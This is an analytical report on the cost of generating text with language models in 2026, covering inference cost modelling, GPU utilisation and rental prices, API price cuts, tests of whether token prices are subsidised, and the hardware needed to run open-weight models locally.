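Batching and memory set the lowest cost at which an operator can produce text. Most operators charge more than that because their customers want answers quickly. Erdil's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates how much that speed costs. For a given model and chip, it compares different numbers of chips, batch sizes and ways of dividing the work to find the fastest service possible at each cost per token.

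Dividing the model among more chips speeds up the reading, because each chip has less to read. But the chips must combine their partial results four times in each layer, and each exchange takes at least 7 microseconds, plus another 4 to start the next operation. For a model with 80 layers, these delays add about 3.5 milliseconds per token. They grow with the number of chips, so adding too many makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, Erdil puts the limit at 152 tokens a second, on 24 H100s. Smaller batches shorten the exchanges, but then fewer users share the cost. A fast service therefore needs more chips and serves fewer users on each.

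Erdil picks one point on each curve by assuming that a token's value to customers rises steeply with its speed. An exponent of about 3 fitted market data from 2024, so customers would pay up to eight times as much for twice the speed. The results below use an exponent of 4, H100s at \$2 an hour, 8-bit parameters and speculative decoding.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Requests at once |
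|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | \$0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | \$1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | \$1.10 | 54 | 247 |

DeepSeek-V3 costs nearly as much here as Llama 3.1 405B, although it has less than a tenth as many active parameters. This is partly because the point chosen for DeepSeek-V3 is almost twice as fast, and partly because a batch of 247 requests makes the chips read practically all of its experts.

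Erdil compared an early version of the model with listings from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks model prices and speeds. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips sold Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for \$0.20 per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for \$0.90. Both speeds were within a factor of two of the calculated maximum, and the prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. In Erdil's model, speed is also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a dense model's size, which agrees with leading providers' speeds for the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

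The full version of the model matched the offers less well at first. The 70-billion-parameter offer was faster than the model allowed, even with 8-bit parameters, until Erdil added speculative decoding. Providers rarely disclose whether they use such methods, so an outsider can explain a surprising price by assuming a different set-up. Erdil says the model needed no fitting to data, which is true of its curves but not of the exponent used to select a point on them. The match with 2024 prices is good evidence that the model estimates the main costs to within a factor of about two.

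A producer of bulk text doesn't need the speed that chatbot users pay for, because nobody reads the text as it is generated and a batch can finish overnight. Erdil's figure for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits is \$0.70 at a speed that suits customers who want quick replies, while chips running at full capacity would produce the same tokens for \$0.11. A producer who can wait can get some of the way towards the lower figure.

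### Chips waiting for work

All these calculations assume that enough requests are waiting to fill the batch. Patil measured what happens when they aren't. The tests ran on a rented Microsoft Azure machine with two H100s and used three open-weight models, each at 16 and 8 bits: the dense Llama 3.1 8B and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. Patil sent each of the six set-ups between 1 and 200 requests a second, with 512 tokens in each prompt and 256 in each answer, and divided the rent by the output. The rent was Azure's list price of \$6.98 per GPU-hour, so the dollar figures are high. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, on one H100, they were:

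| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | \$0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | \$0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | \$0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 200 | \$0.31 | 3.7 seconds |

At one request a second, the chip generates only 256 tokens a second, though it can generate about 6,200. The rent is the same either way, so each token costs 24 times as much as it would at full load. Across the six set-ups, this ratio ranged from 17.5 to 36.3.

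Patil also gives a wider range for the whole study, from \$0.21 to \$15.25 per million output tokens. The lower figure is for Qwen3-30B-A3B at 8 bits on one busy H100, and the higher one is for Mixtral at 16 bits on two H100s receiving one request a second. Some of that 73-fold difference comes from the model and the extra chip. The range of 17.5 to 36.3 measures the effect of load better, because it compares each set-up with itself at different loads.

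Much of the gap in cost per token between quiet and busy chips comes from dividing a fixed rent by fewer tokens. In the tests, the chip filled up at between 25 and 50 requests a second for most set-ups. Patil repeated the main tests on A100s and found the same pattern with a smaller gap, of 7.0 to 11.4 times. Costs on one set-up varied by only a fraction of a percent between repeat runs. When Patil varied the lengths of the prompts and answers, as real users would, the gap widened to 39 times for one set-up and 48 for another.

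The lowest costs also came with long queues. At the cheapest point in the table, the slowest one percent of requests waited more than seven seconds for a first token. When Patil required the first token within 0.3 seconds for 99 percent of requests and a steady pace after that, costs rose by 13 to 91 percent, depending on the set-up. Delays matter to a chatbot company but hardly at all to someone generating articles in bulk, for whom prompt length matters more. At 25 requests a second, 4,096-token prompts with 1,024-token answers cost 2.4 to 2.7 times as much per output token as the short exchanges. A website that pastes whole articles into its prompts for rewriting would face a similar increase.

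Patil describes one request a second as close to idle, but at that rate a chip writes 22 million tokens a day, equal to 22,000 articles of 1,000 tokens. Someone who keeps an H100 running all day to write 100 articles is far below the lowest rate on Patil's scale. Most online cost calculators don't show this. Patil looked at more than 15 and found that they either ask users to guess the utilisation or assume that the chip is always full.

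### What an hour on a chip costs

The \$2 an hour in the worked example was a fair price for an H100 in 2025 but is low for late 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the price of most one-year H100 contracts fell from \$2.65–\$3.30 per GPU-hour in the second half of 2023 to \$1.45–\$1.95 in October 2025, then rose to \$2.10–\$2.70 by April 2026.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to growing use of AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, and to a jump in memory prices that made new servers more expensive. H100s for rent without a contract were sold out from February to April. SemiAnalysis sells market data and helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in the market it describes. However, it bases the index on surveys of more than 100 participants and checks it against actual deals.

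Rental prices in the autumn of 2026 depend on who is buying. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at \$2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at \$2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was \$3.53. A different measure had reached \$2.95 by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The market may be turning again, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus around the same time.

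At \$2.95 an hour, the 64-request example costs \$0.53 per million tokens instead of \$0.36, or about \$0.80 after correcting for the KV cache and real memory speed. At Azure's list price of \$6.98 an hour, it would cost \$1.26 before those corrections. Rental prices alone can therefore make one person pay more than twice as much as another to run the same model equally well.

Newer chips do more for each dollar, though the improvement comes in jumps. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H100. Companies that buy chips get that gain directly, but renters get it only if the rent rises by less than the performance. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, reads memory at roughly 8 terabytes a second, about 2.4 times as fast as an H100. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis put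 the B200's rent at \$3.68, not much above the H100's, so it was clearly the cheaper way to produce text. By late November, EconoTimes reported \$9.52, more than three times the H100's rent. At that price a B200 reads fewer bytes per dollar than an H100, although its larger memory and support for 4-bit arithmetic could still make it the better choice. EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind its figures, so they are less certain than SemiAnalysis's.

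Patil's results also suggest that rents cancel out much of the difference between chip generations. Azure charged \$3.67 an hour for an A100, about half the price of its H100s, and at full load Mixtral at 16 bits cost \$0.87 per million tokens on either chip. Old chips therefore remain useful for producing cheap text as long as their owners lower the rent to match their slower speed, and a producer that can't get the newest hardware isn't necessarily at a disadvantage.

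Electricity is a small part of the cost. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, based on earlier estimates by Epoch AI, and puts the price of industrial power in the United States at 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the paper's middle value of 0.0005 watt-hours, a million tokens use half a kilowatt-hour, which costs about 4 cents, or about 5 percent of the \$0.80 above. Across the full range, the electricity could cost from under 1 cent to about 15 cents.

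The power needs of whole data centres lead to a similar answer. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts each, which costs about 16 cents an hour per chip. An H100 uses less power than these newer chips, so electricity should make up no more than about 5 percent of a rent of \$2.95 an hour. Very cheap power therefore gives a country only a slight advantage in producing text, and access to chips matters far more. Electricity becomes the main expense only for someone who already owns the chips and treats their purchase price as already spent.

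### The advantage of having enough work

A large provider with thousands of customers can keep its batches full for most of the day. Suppose someone else rents two H100s at \$2.95 an hour each, runs the same 70-billion-parameter model and writes ten articles in an hour. The rent is \$5.90, so each article costs 59 cents. A provider that keeps 64 requests in progress on the same chips pays about 0.08 cents for the same article, or about 1/700 as much.

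The occasional user pays more because the chips are underused, and a small organisation can avoid this if it has enough to write. A producer with 10,000 prompts ready could rent the two chips, run all the prompts in about an hour and a half for around \$8, and then return the chips. Its cost per article would be as low as the provider's. It can even keep the chips busier than the provider can, because it doesn't have to reserve capacity for customers who might arrive.

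Providers can still run the largest models for less than a producer could. Mixture-of-experts models on the scale of Kimi K3 need hundreds or thousands of simultaneous requests before batching saves much money, and enough chips to hold all those texts in memory. A producer would need a very large job to fill such a system even for an hour. Large providers also have engineers to tune the software. An API customer who wants only ten articles still gets most of these savings, because the provider processes them in the same batch as other customers' requests.

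## What do buyers pay, and does the price cover the cost?

In November 2026, a million tokens of output cost 50 cents from the cheapest OpenAI and Anthropic models and \$40 from the best ones on general sale. A model's list price is only one measure of what text costs. The price of a given level of ability falls whenever a cheaper model matches an older one. The average price buyers pay also falls when they switch to cheaper models, even if no provider changes its prices.

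### List prices in autumn 2026

The prices below are standard API prices per million tokens. They come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing*, Google's price list and, for DeepSeek, a report by TechNode (2026). *How much do tokens really cost?* (Wickham, 2026) gives Moonshot's own price for Kimi K3. The article in the table is 1,000 tokens long and is written from a 200-token prompt, with no reasoning tokens.

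| Level | Model | Input | Output | One article | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | \$0.10 | \$0.50 | 0.05 cents | 22 September |
| Cheapest | Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | \$0.10 | \$0.50 | 0.05 cents | 13 November |
| Cheapest | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | \$0.15 | \$0.60 | 0.06 cents | 10 September |
| Cheapest | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | \$0.30 | \$2.50 | 0.26 cents | 11 October |
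| Middle | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | \$0.75 | \$3.75 | 0.39 cents | 11 October |
| Middle | GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | \$2 | \$10 | 1.0 cents | 21 November |
| Middle | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | \$2 | \$10 | 1.0 cents | 13 November |
| Middle | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | \$3 | \$15 | 1.6 cents | 3 November |
| Middle | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | \$4 | \$20 | 2.1 cents | 13 November |
| Top | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | \$8 | \$40 | 4.2 cents | 21 November |
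| Top | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | \$8 | \$40 | 4.2 cents | 13 November |

A model that writes ten tokens for each one the reader sees would raise these article costs about tenfold, to between half a cent and 40 cents. Prices also depend on how soon the buyer needs an answer. Anthropic and Google halve their prices for batches of requests that can wait. OpenAI discounts background requests on some models by 30 percent for a two-hour completion window and 40 percent for an eight-hour window. Anthropic doubles the price of Fable 5.2 for up to 2.5 times the speed.

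Prices per token are not perfectly comparable, because models divide text differently. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it cut the input price from \$15 to \$5 per million tokens, as PYMNTS's *Google and Anthropic Drop AI Prices and Release New Models* reported. With Opus 4.7, it introduced a new tokenizer that may use up to 35 percent more tokens for the same text. Opus 5.5 costs \$4 per million tokens, but text that took a million tokens on Opus 4.5 could cost as much as \$5.40 on the newer model.

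### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices repeatedly between July and November. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes up to the end of September, and the later ones are on the companies' own pages.

| Model family | Earlier output price | Later output price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (OpenAI) | \$6 (26 June) | \$0.50 (22 September) | 92% |
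| Sol (OpenAI) | \$30 (26 June) | \$10 (22 September) | 67% |
| Astra (OpenAI) | \$50 (3 September) | \$40 (21 November) | 20% |
| Opus (Anthropic) | \$25 (24 July) | \$20 (22 September) | 20% |
| Fable (Anthropic) | \$50 (1 September) | \$40 (13 November) | 20% |

Woolf also counts large cuts in the price of cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and can reuse. A programming agent resends its whole conversation at every step, so cached input makes up most of its bill. Woolf estimates that switching such an agent from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 saves 40 to 60 percent in total. Someone who uses short prompts to generate articles saves only about 20 percent.

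Competition explains much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic announced cheaper models on the same day in September, and Woolf argues that they are reacting to each other and to cheap open-weight models. Lower costs explain some of it too. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5". OpenAI made its largest single cut, 80 percent off GPT-5.6 Luna, only five weeks after announcing the model. Running costs are unlikely to have fallen that far in that time, so OpenAI either had been earning a very wide margin on Luna or decided to sell it near or below cost.

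### The price of a given ability

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of ability had fallen. It used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and users' preferences between chatbots. For each score that a well-known model had reached, it tracked the price of the cheapest model that scored at least as high, and fitted a trend. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

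The slowest price decline was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level at programming, which cost \$3.25 per million tokens in June 2023 and \$0.12 eighteen months later. The fastest appears to be for GPT-4o's level on PhD-level science questions, an estimate based on four models released within seven months. That price fell 62-fold, from \$7.50 to \$0.12, and extending the trend to a full year gives the 900-fold rate. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. Fitting a trend also makes some declines look steeper. For GPT-4's level on the science questions, Epoch AI reports a 40-fold decline per year, while the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold.

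The chatbot comparison is probably the closest of the six to ordinary writing, because it ranks models by which answers people prefer. Using a model that matched GPT-4 on it cost \$37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and \$0.07 in October 2024.

More recent releases show the same pattern over shorter periods. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 at \$10 for input and \$50 for output, and Opus 5.5 three weeks later at \$4 and \$20. Opus 5.5 does better on all but one of the measures that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for both models. The price of that level of ability therefore fell 60 percent in three weeks, at least on tests that Anthropic chose. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price. Woolf found the two comparable, but this was one user's impression.

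The cheapest tokens, however, cost no less than they did two years ago. Epoch AI calculates prices using three input tokens for every output token. On that basis, GPT-6 Luna costs \$0.20 per million tokens, nearly three times as much as the cheapest model in the 2025 study. Buyers of the cheapest models now get a much better model for a similar price. A publisher that was satisfied with the quality of text in 2024 already had most of the saving by then.

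A model with a low price per token can use more tokens to do the same work, so some comparisons use the cost of a whole task instead. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that in August 2026 an average task on one set of benchmarks cost \$0.03 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and \$0.05 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a model of similar ability, both at their highest reasoning setting.

### What buyers pay on average

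Ramp, a company that manages business spending, calculates the average price its American customers pay for a million tokens. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that this price peaked at \$1.15 in March 2026 and had dropped 41 percent, to 68 cents, by early September. Woolf cites figures from Vercel's gateway showing that a token cost 43 percent as much in October as in April. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, notes that no single token price covers all activity, but that several public indexes had fallen.

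Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the decline to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper, simpler models. Some companies now steer employees away from the most advanced models by default. These models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September.

By a rough calculation, this shift from 53 to 45 percent would lower the average price by about 10 percent with no change in list prices. This assumes that a token from a frontier model costs five times as much as any other token, which was the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Over roughly the same weeks, the average price that Ramp's customers paid fell 38 percent at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22 percent at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Most of the fall must therefore have come from price cuts, more use of cached input, or moves from one cheaper model to another. Ramp's published averages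 don't show how much each of these contributed.

The average price is also a poor guide to the cost of an article. At 68 cents per million tokens, it is far below the \$10 price of a mid-range model's output, probably because businesses buy mostly input and much of it is cached. Someone generating articles from short prompts buys mostly output and pays close to the output price.

### Testing the claim that prices are subsidised

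Many people suspect that AI companies sell tokens at a loss to win customers and will raise prices later. Outsiders can't check this directly for a closed model because its developer publishes neither its size nor its running cost. An open-weight model is easier to check because anyone can work out what it costs to run. Hadley Wickham, who develops software for data scientists, did this for Kimi K3 in November 2026.

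| Step | Wickham's figure |
|---|---|
| Server with eight recent Nvidia chips | \$550,000 |
| Loan for the server, three years at 8 percent | about \$17,000 a month |
| All costs, with housing, bandwidth and power | about \$23,000 a month |
| Speed | 48,000 tokens a second, or 124 billion a month |
| Output at 75 percent utilisation | 93 billion tokens a month |
| Cost | \$0.25 per million tokens |

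Wickham collected the prices of 21 hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Six of them, including Moonshot, charge \$3 per million input tokens, \$15 per million output tokens and \$0.30 per million cached input tokens. Wickham assumes usage typical of a programming agent, with 20 input tokens for each output token and 95 percent of the input cached. For that mix, the six hosts charge an average of \$1.13 per million tokens, about 4.5 times the estimated cost. Across all 21 hosts, the average ranges from \$0.59 to \$1.81.

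Hosts could still cover their server costs at a much lower utilisation than the estimate assumes. A host charging \$1.13 would break even at only 16 percent utilisation, and the cheapest host, charging \$0.59, would break even at about 31 percent.

The price of chips is a greater weakness of the estimate. Wickham puts the rent for these chips at about \$4 an hour each, which makes renting cost nearly the same per month as buying. EconoTimes's late-November figure for the slightly older B200 was \$9.52 an hour. At that rent, the cost rises to about \$0.60 per million tokens, still around half of what the six hosts charge but just above the cheapest host's price. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell while chip rents rose during 2026, which would reduce the margins of any host that rents its chips at current rates.

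The speed of 48,000 tokens a second is harder to check. At the B200's memory speed, eight chips need about 22 milliseconds to read all of Kimi K3's parameters, so they would have to serve more than 1,000 requests at once to write that fast. The figure is more plausible if it includes prompt tokens, which chips process much faster than they write new ones. In that case, output costs more than \$0.25 per million tokens, and an article publisher buys mainly output. But even if the server wrote only 4,800 tokens a second, output would cost \$2.50 per million tokens, which is still well below the \$15 price.

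Wickham leaves out the cost of staff, and a real host also needs spare machines and has to find customers. He used Claude to work out the costs and warns that the analysis could contain a deeper flaw. His employer, Posit, resells access to models that it buys from one of the six hosts. None of this is enough to turn the 4.5-fold gap at the \$1.13 price into a loss, though some of the cheapest hosts may well be losing money.

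DeepSeek reported that on one day in late February 2025, it ran DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on an average of about 227 machines, each with eight H800 chips. At \$2 per chip-hour, the machines cost \$87,072 for the day. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, so the cost was about \$0.11 per million tokens, input and output combined. At R1's full prices, those tokens would have brought in \$562,027, about 6.5 times the cost. DeepSeek said its real income was much lower because V3 was cheaper, its website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night. Its full API price was therefore well above the cost of the chips, but the figures don't show whether the whole service made a profit.

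The best evidence for closed models is indirect. If research made up the same share of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2025, serving customers cost about \$4 billion, less than 25% of its revenue. On that estimate, Anthropic sells its tokens for well over what they cost to produce, and its operating loss comes from research and other expenses.

### Subscriptions, free use and training

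Subsidies are more likely in subscriptions. Wickham cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that a \$200 monthly plan gives access to tokens worth \$2,000 to \$10,000 at API prices. Those tokens cost the provider less than that to supply, because API prices include a margin. If the cost were 22 percent of the price, as in Wickham's estimate for Kimi K3, a subscriber would have to use about \$900 worth of tokens before the provider lost money on running the model. Someone who used the full \$10,000 worth would cost the provider \$2,200. Providers can still profit from such plans if most subscribers use much less than their allowance.

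Google also lets developers use some models for free, within limits, and uses what they send to improve its products. A small producer of text can therefore get tokens below cost through a subscription or a free account, but a large one will usually reach the limits and have to pay API prices.

Another objection is that a price can cover the cost of running a model without covering the cost of training it. Wickham accepts this, citing an estimate that Kimi K3's training might have cost several hundred million dollars, paid by Moonshot's investors. The estimate is far higher than the formula's figure for the final run alone, but it could be right if it includes experiments.

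If the total were \$300 million, Moonshot would need to sell about 340 trillion tokens at Wickham's margin of \$0.88 per million to earn it back. That is a year's output from about 300 of the servers in the estimate. Twenty other hosts sell Moonshot's model without having paid to train it, so Moonshot has little room to add training costs to its price. Current prices may therefore be too low to pay for the next open-weight model. But the money for Kimi K3 has already been spent, and a host can keep selling the model profitably even if Moonshot's investors never get their money back.

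### Could prices rise again?

Some prices are already rising. Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash is due to double on 1 January 2027, which would raise the cost of the article in the table from 0.39 to 0.78 cents. DeepSeek's price increase in summer 2026 is a better test of how competition affects prices, because other companies sell the same models.

DeepSeek had charged \$0.14 for input and \$0.28 for output on V4-Flash. By early September, its *Models & Pricing* listed \$0.22 and \$0.66 for off-peak hours and twice as much at peak times, so output cost between 2.4 and 4.7 times as much as before. Customers could avoid the whole increase by changing hosts. In late August, Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* listed the same weights at \$0.09 for input and \$0.18 for output, with the output price halved for buyers who could wait up to 24 hours.

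DeepSeek replaced the model with V4.1 Flash on 10 September, at slightly lower prices. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* compares nine hosts of the new model, including DeepSeek. Four charge less than DeepSeek's peak price of \$1.20 for output, the cheapest at \$0.42 with a temporary discount. The other four charge the same as DeepSeek. Many hosts of Kimi K3 also match Moonshot's price, so some hosts would probably raise their prices if a developer did, but buyers could avoid the increase if even one reliable host kept its old price.

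If a host charges far more than it costs to run an open-weight model, another company can download the weights, rent chips and offer a lower price. A large buyer can also run the model itself. If investors are paying for discounts on Kimi K3, ending them might raise the lowest output price from \$9.33 to the \$15 that the six hosts charge, an increase of about 60 percent.

Higher chip rents raise costs for every host that rents, so competition doesn't protect buyers from them. Competition also limits the price of closed models only if buyers accept an open-weight model as a substitute. According to Roytburg, 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-weight or Chinese models, and Anthropic's customers have paid nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI's all year. Developers could also stop publishing weights. Buyers would then still get competitive prices on today's open models,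 but they would have to pay whatever the owners charge for newer models.

Today's open models are already good enough for routine articles, and prices could rise a lot before it mattered. If GPT-6 Luna became ten times as expensive, a 1,000-token article would cost half a cent.

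## What does it take to run a model on one's own hardware?

People who run a model on their own machine pay no per-token fee, but the machine needs enough memory to hold the whole model. A gaming computer can run a model that writes a competent article. The largest open-weight models need a server that costs as much as a house.

### Working out the memory

A short formula gives the requirement:

memory ≈ total parameters × bytes per parameter + working space

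The working space holds the KV cache for the texts in progress and the software's own data. In August 2025, Epoch AI used this formula to find the largest model that fits on one gaming card. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 14.6 gigabytes. The cache for an 8,000-token text adds about 7 gigabytes and the software about 2, which fills a 24-gigabyte card. A 32-gigabyte card can hold about 40 billion parameters.

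The longer the text, the smaller the model a card can hold. Epoch AI notes that some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer, and it estimates that the cache for an answer of that length takes about 16 gigabytes. That would leave room on a 24-gigabyte card for only about 11 billion parameters.

Some newer designs need less memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular program for running models, reports that most layers of Kimi K3 keep a fixed-size record instead of a cache that grows with the text. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in early December 2026, has about 35 billion main parameters and another 20.5 billion in a lookup table. The software can leave the table on an ordinary disk and read only the rows it needs.

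### Fewer bits per parameter

A 27-billion-parameter model with the usual 16-bit parameters needs 54 gigabytes of memory to hold them, plus working space. Quantisation reduces this by rounding the parameters. In a typical 4-bit scheme, the software divides the parameters into small groups, stores a scale for each group, and rounds each parameter to one of 16 steps on that scale. The scales take up some space, and the software often stores the most sensitive parameters in more bits, so the average is a little over half a byte per parameter.

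Unsloth makes quantised versions of open models. Its guide *Qwen4 35B-A3B* lists the memory each version needs when the lookup table is kept on disk. The figures exclude working space.

| Version | Memory for the parameters | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 40.5 GB | Two 24 GB cards |
| 4-bit | 20.5–24.7 GB | One 24 GB card, for the smaller files |
| 3-bit | 17.2–19.4 GB | One 24 GB card, with room for longer texts |
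| 2-bit | 11.9–16.1 GB | One 16 GB card, for the smaller files |
| 1-bit | 9.8–10.8 GB | One 12 GB card, for short texts |

Rounding makes every parameter slightly wrong, and the errors can add up to worse text. The loss of quality seems small at 4 bits. The technology news site VentureBeat describes 4-bit versions of the earlier Qwen3.5 models as "near-lossless". The cloud company Lambda notes that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit parameters, so its 4-bit version is the original, not a reduced copy. Epoch AI warns that more extreme quantisation tends to reduce quality significantly. Someone with a 12-gigabyte card may therefore get better results from a smaller model at 4 bits than from Qwen4 at 1 bit.

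### Three levels of hardware

The table gives rough figures for machines that run all day. The figures are based on an assumed household electricity price of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and, for the large server, a commercial estimate.

| | Laptop or single gaming card | Workstation or small server | Eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | \$2,500 for a card (2025) to \$5,000 for a laptop (2026) | \$5,000 to \$30,000 | \$550,000 (November 2026) |
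| Example model | Qwen4-35B-A3B, 4-bit | The same at 8-bit, or a 30-billion-parameter model at 16-bit | Kimi K3 |
| Tokens a day, one text at a time | 11–14 million | 14 million | 10 million |
| Tokens a day, in batches | About 86 million | Up to 536 million with a small model | About 200 million |
| Electricity a day | \$0.60–\$3 | About \$4 | About \$23 |
| Who can buy it | An individual | A small business or a local campaign | A company, a university or a state agency |

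A laptop or a single graphics card can already generate text faster than anyone can read it. Mark Bartlett tested Qwen4 for InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* and got about 127 tokens a second from an RTX 3090, a 24-gigabyte gaming card that Nvidia launched in 2020. At that rate, the card would produce about 11 million tokens a day, or 11,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. A 12-gigabyte RTX 3060 reached 34 tokens a second. The model is this fast because it uses fewer than 4 billion parameters for each token, so the card has little data to read from memory. RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026), a collection of users' measurements, lists 166.8 tokens a second with speculative decoding on Apple's M5 Max, a laptop chip.

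Setting up the software still takes some care. Bartlett found that forcing Qwen4's lookup table onto the graphics card made the model 60 times slower.

Owning the machine saves little money if it generates one text at a time. A computer with an RTX 3090 draws perhaps half a kilowatt, so electricity costs about \$2 a day, or 0.02 cents per article. The cheapest API models cost about 0.05 cents per article. A \$2,500 machine would have to run day and night for about two years to pay for itself. Someone who wants only a few hundred articles would therefore buy one for privacy or independence from a provider rather than to save money.

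**A workstation** mainly adds memory. Two RTX 3090s reached 163.8 tokens a second on ordinary prose in RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* (2026). That is only 29 percent more than Bartlett got from one, though the software and quantisation differed. But the pair can hold the 8-bit version of Qwen4, or more texts at once. A small server with one H100, at an illustrative \$20,000 for the chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. In Patil's tests, an H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model in batches generated about 6,200 tokens a second, or 536 million a day, more than most organisations of this size could use.

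Kimi K3 needs at least an eight-GPU server. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the model's files at 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, because some parts use more bits. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 0.7 terabytes for caches and other working space. Nvidia's previous chip, the B200, has less memory, so the model needs sixteen of them.

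For a single user, this hardware is no faster than a gaming card running a small model. In vLLM's test, Kimi K3 generated 118 tokens a second on sixteen GB300 chips. Speculative decoding raised the speed to 370, but it helps less with prose than with code. The large model accepted about 2.6 tokens per step in creative writing and 4.7 in programming, where the next words are easier to guess.

The server is therefore economical only with large batches. If Wickham's 48,000 tokens a second include 20 input tokens for each output token, the server generates about 2,300 output tokens a second, or about 200 million a day. Someone generating articles from short prompts could expect more.

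Wickham puts the power bill at about \$700 a month. The machine gives off too much heat for an ordinary room, and a commercial data centre would charge about \$3,750 a month to house it. The owner might get \$150,000 back by selling the machine after three years.

Serving many customers takes several such machines. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for production use. That would mean eight servers, which would cost \$4.4 million at Wickham's price. Renting requires less money up front. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s for \$64 an hour, so a small group could afford to run its own copy of one of the largest open models for a day, at about \$1,500.

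### Can one card write 86 million tokens a day?

A card that produces 1,000 tokens a second in batches generates 86.4 million tokens a day. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 65 million words, or 86,400 articles of 750 words. Electricity would cost about \$3 a day. If the owner could use all that text, the \$2,500 machine would pay for itself in about two months, compared with buying the same output at the cheapest API prices.

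The gaming-card speeds above are for one text at a time, so they don't show whether a card can reach 1,000 tokens a second. Patil's H100 result allows a rough estimate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a 32-gigabyte gaming card, has about a fifth of the H100's arithmetic speed and a little over half its memory speed. The same small model would generate about 1,300 tokens a second on the RTX 5090 if its speed scaled with arithmetic speed, and about 3,300 if it scaled with memory speed. For the older RTX 3090, the range is 450 to 1,700.

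The figure of 1,000 is therefore reasonable for the best gaming card and possible for an older one. But the scaling assumes that the software works equally well on both kinds of chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports "severe software and inference engine bottlenecks". Memory is another limit. In Bartlett's test, Qwen4 filled 93 percent of the RTX 3090's memory, which leaves little room for the caches of a large batch. A producer with that card would need the 3-bit version or a smaller model.

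Data-centre chips can reach 1,000 tokens a second even with much larger models. vLLM (2026) reported 3,072 tokens a second per chip for a DeepSeek model on two GB300s, with prompts of 2,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. If that count includes the prompts, each chip generated about 1,000 tokens a second.

### How far behind are the models that fit at home?

Epoch AI's 2025 study compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average time between the lines. The small models trailed by 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' general index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag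 in real use may be longer.

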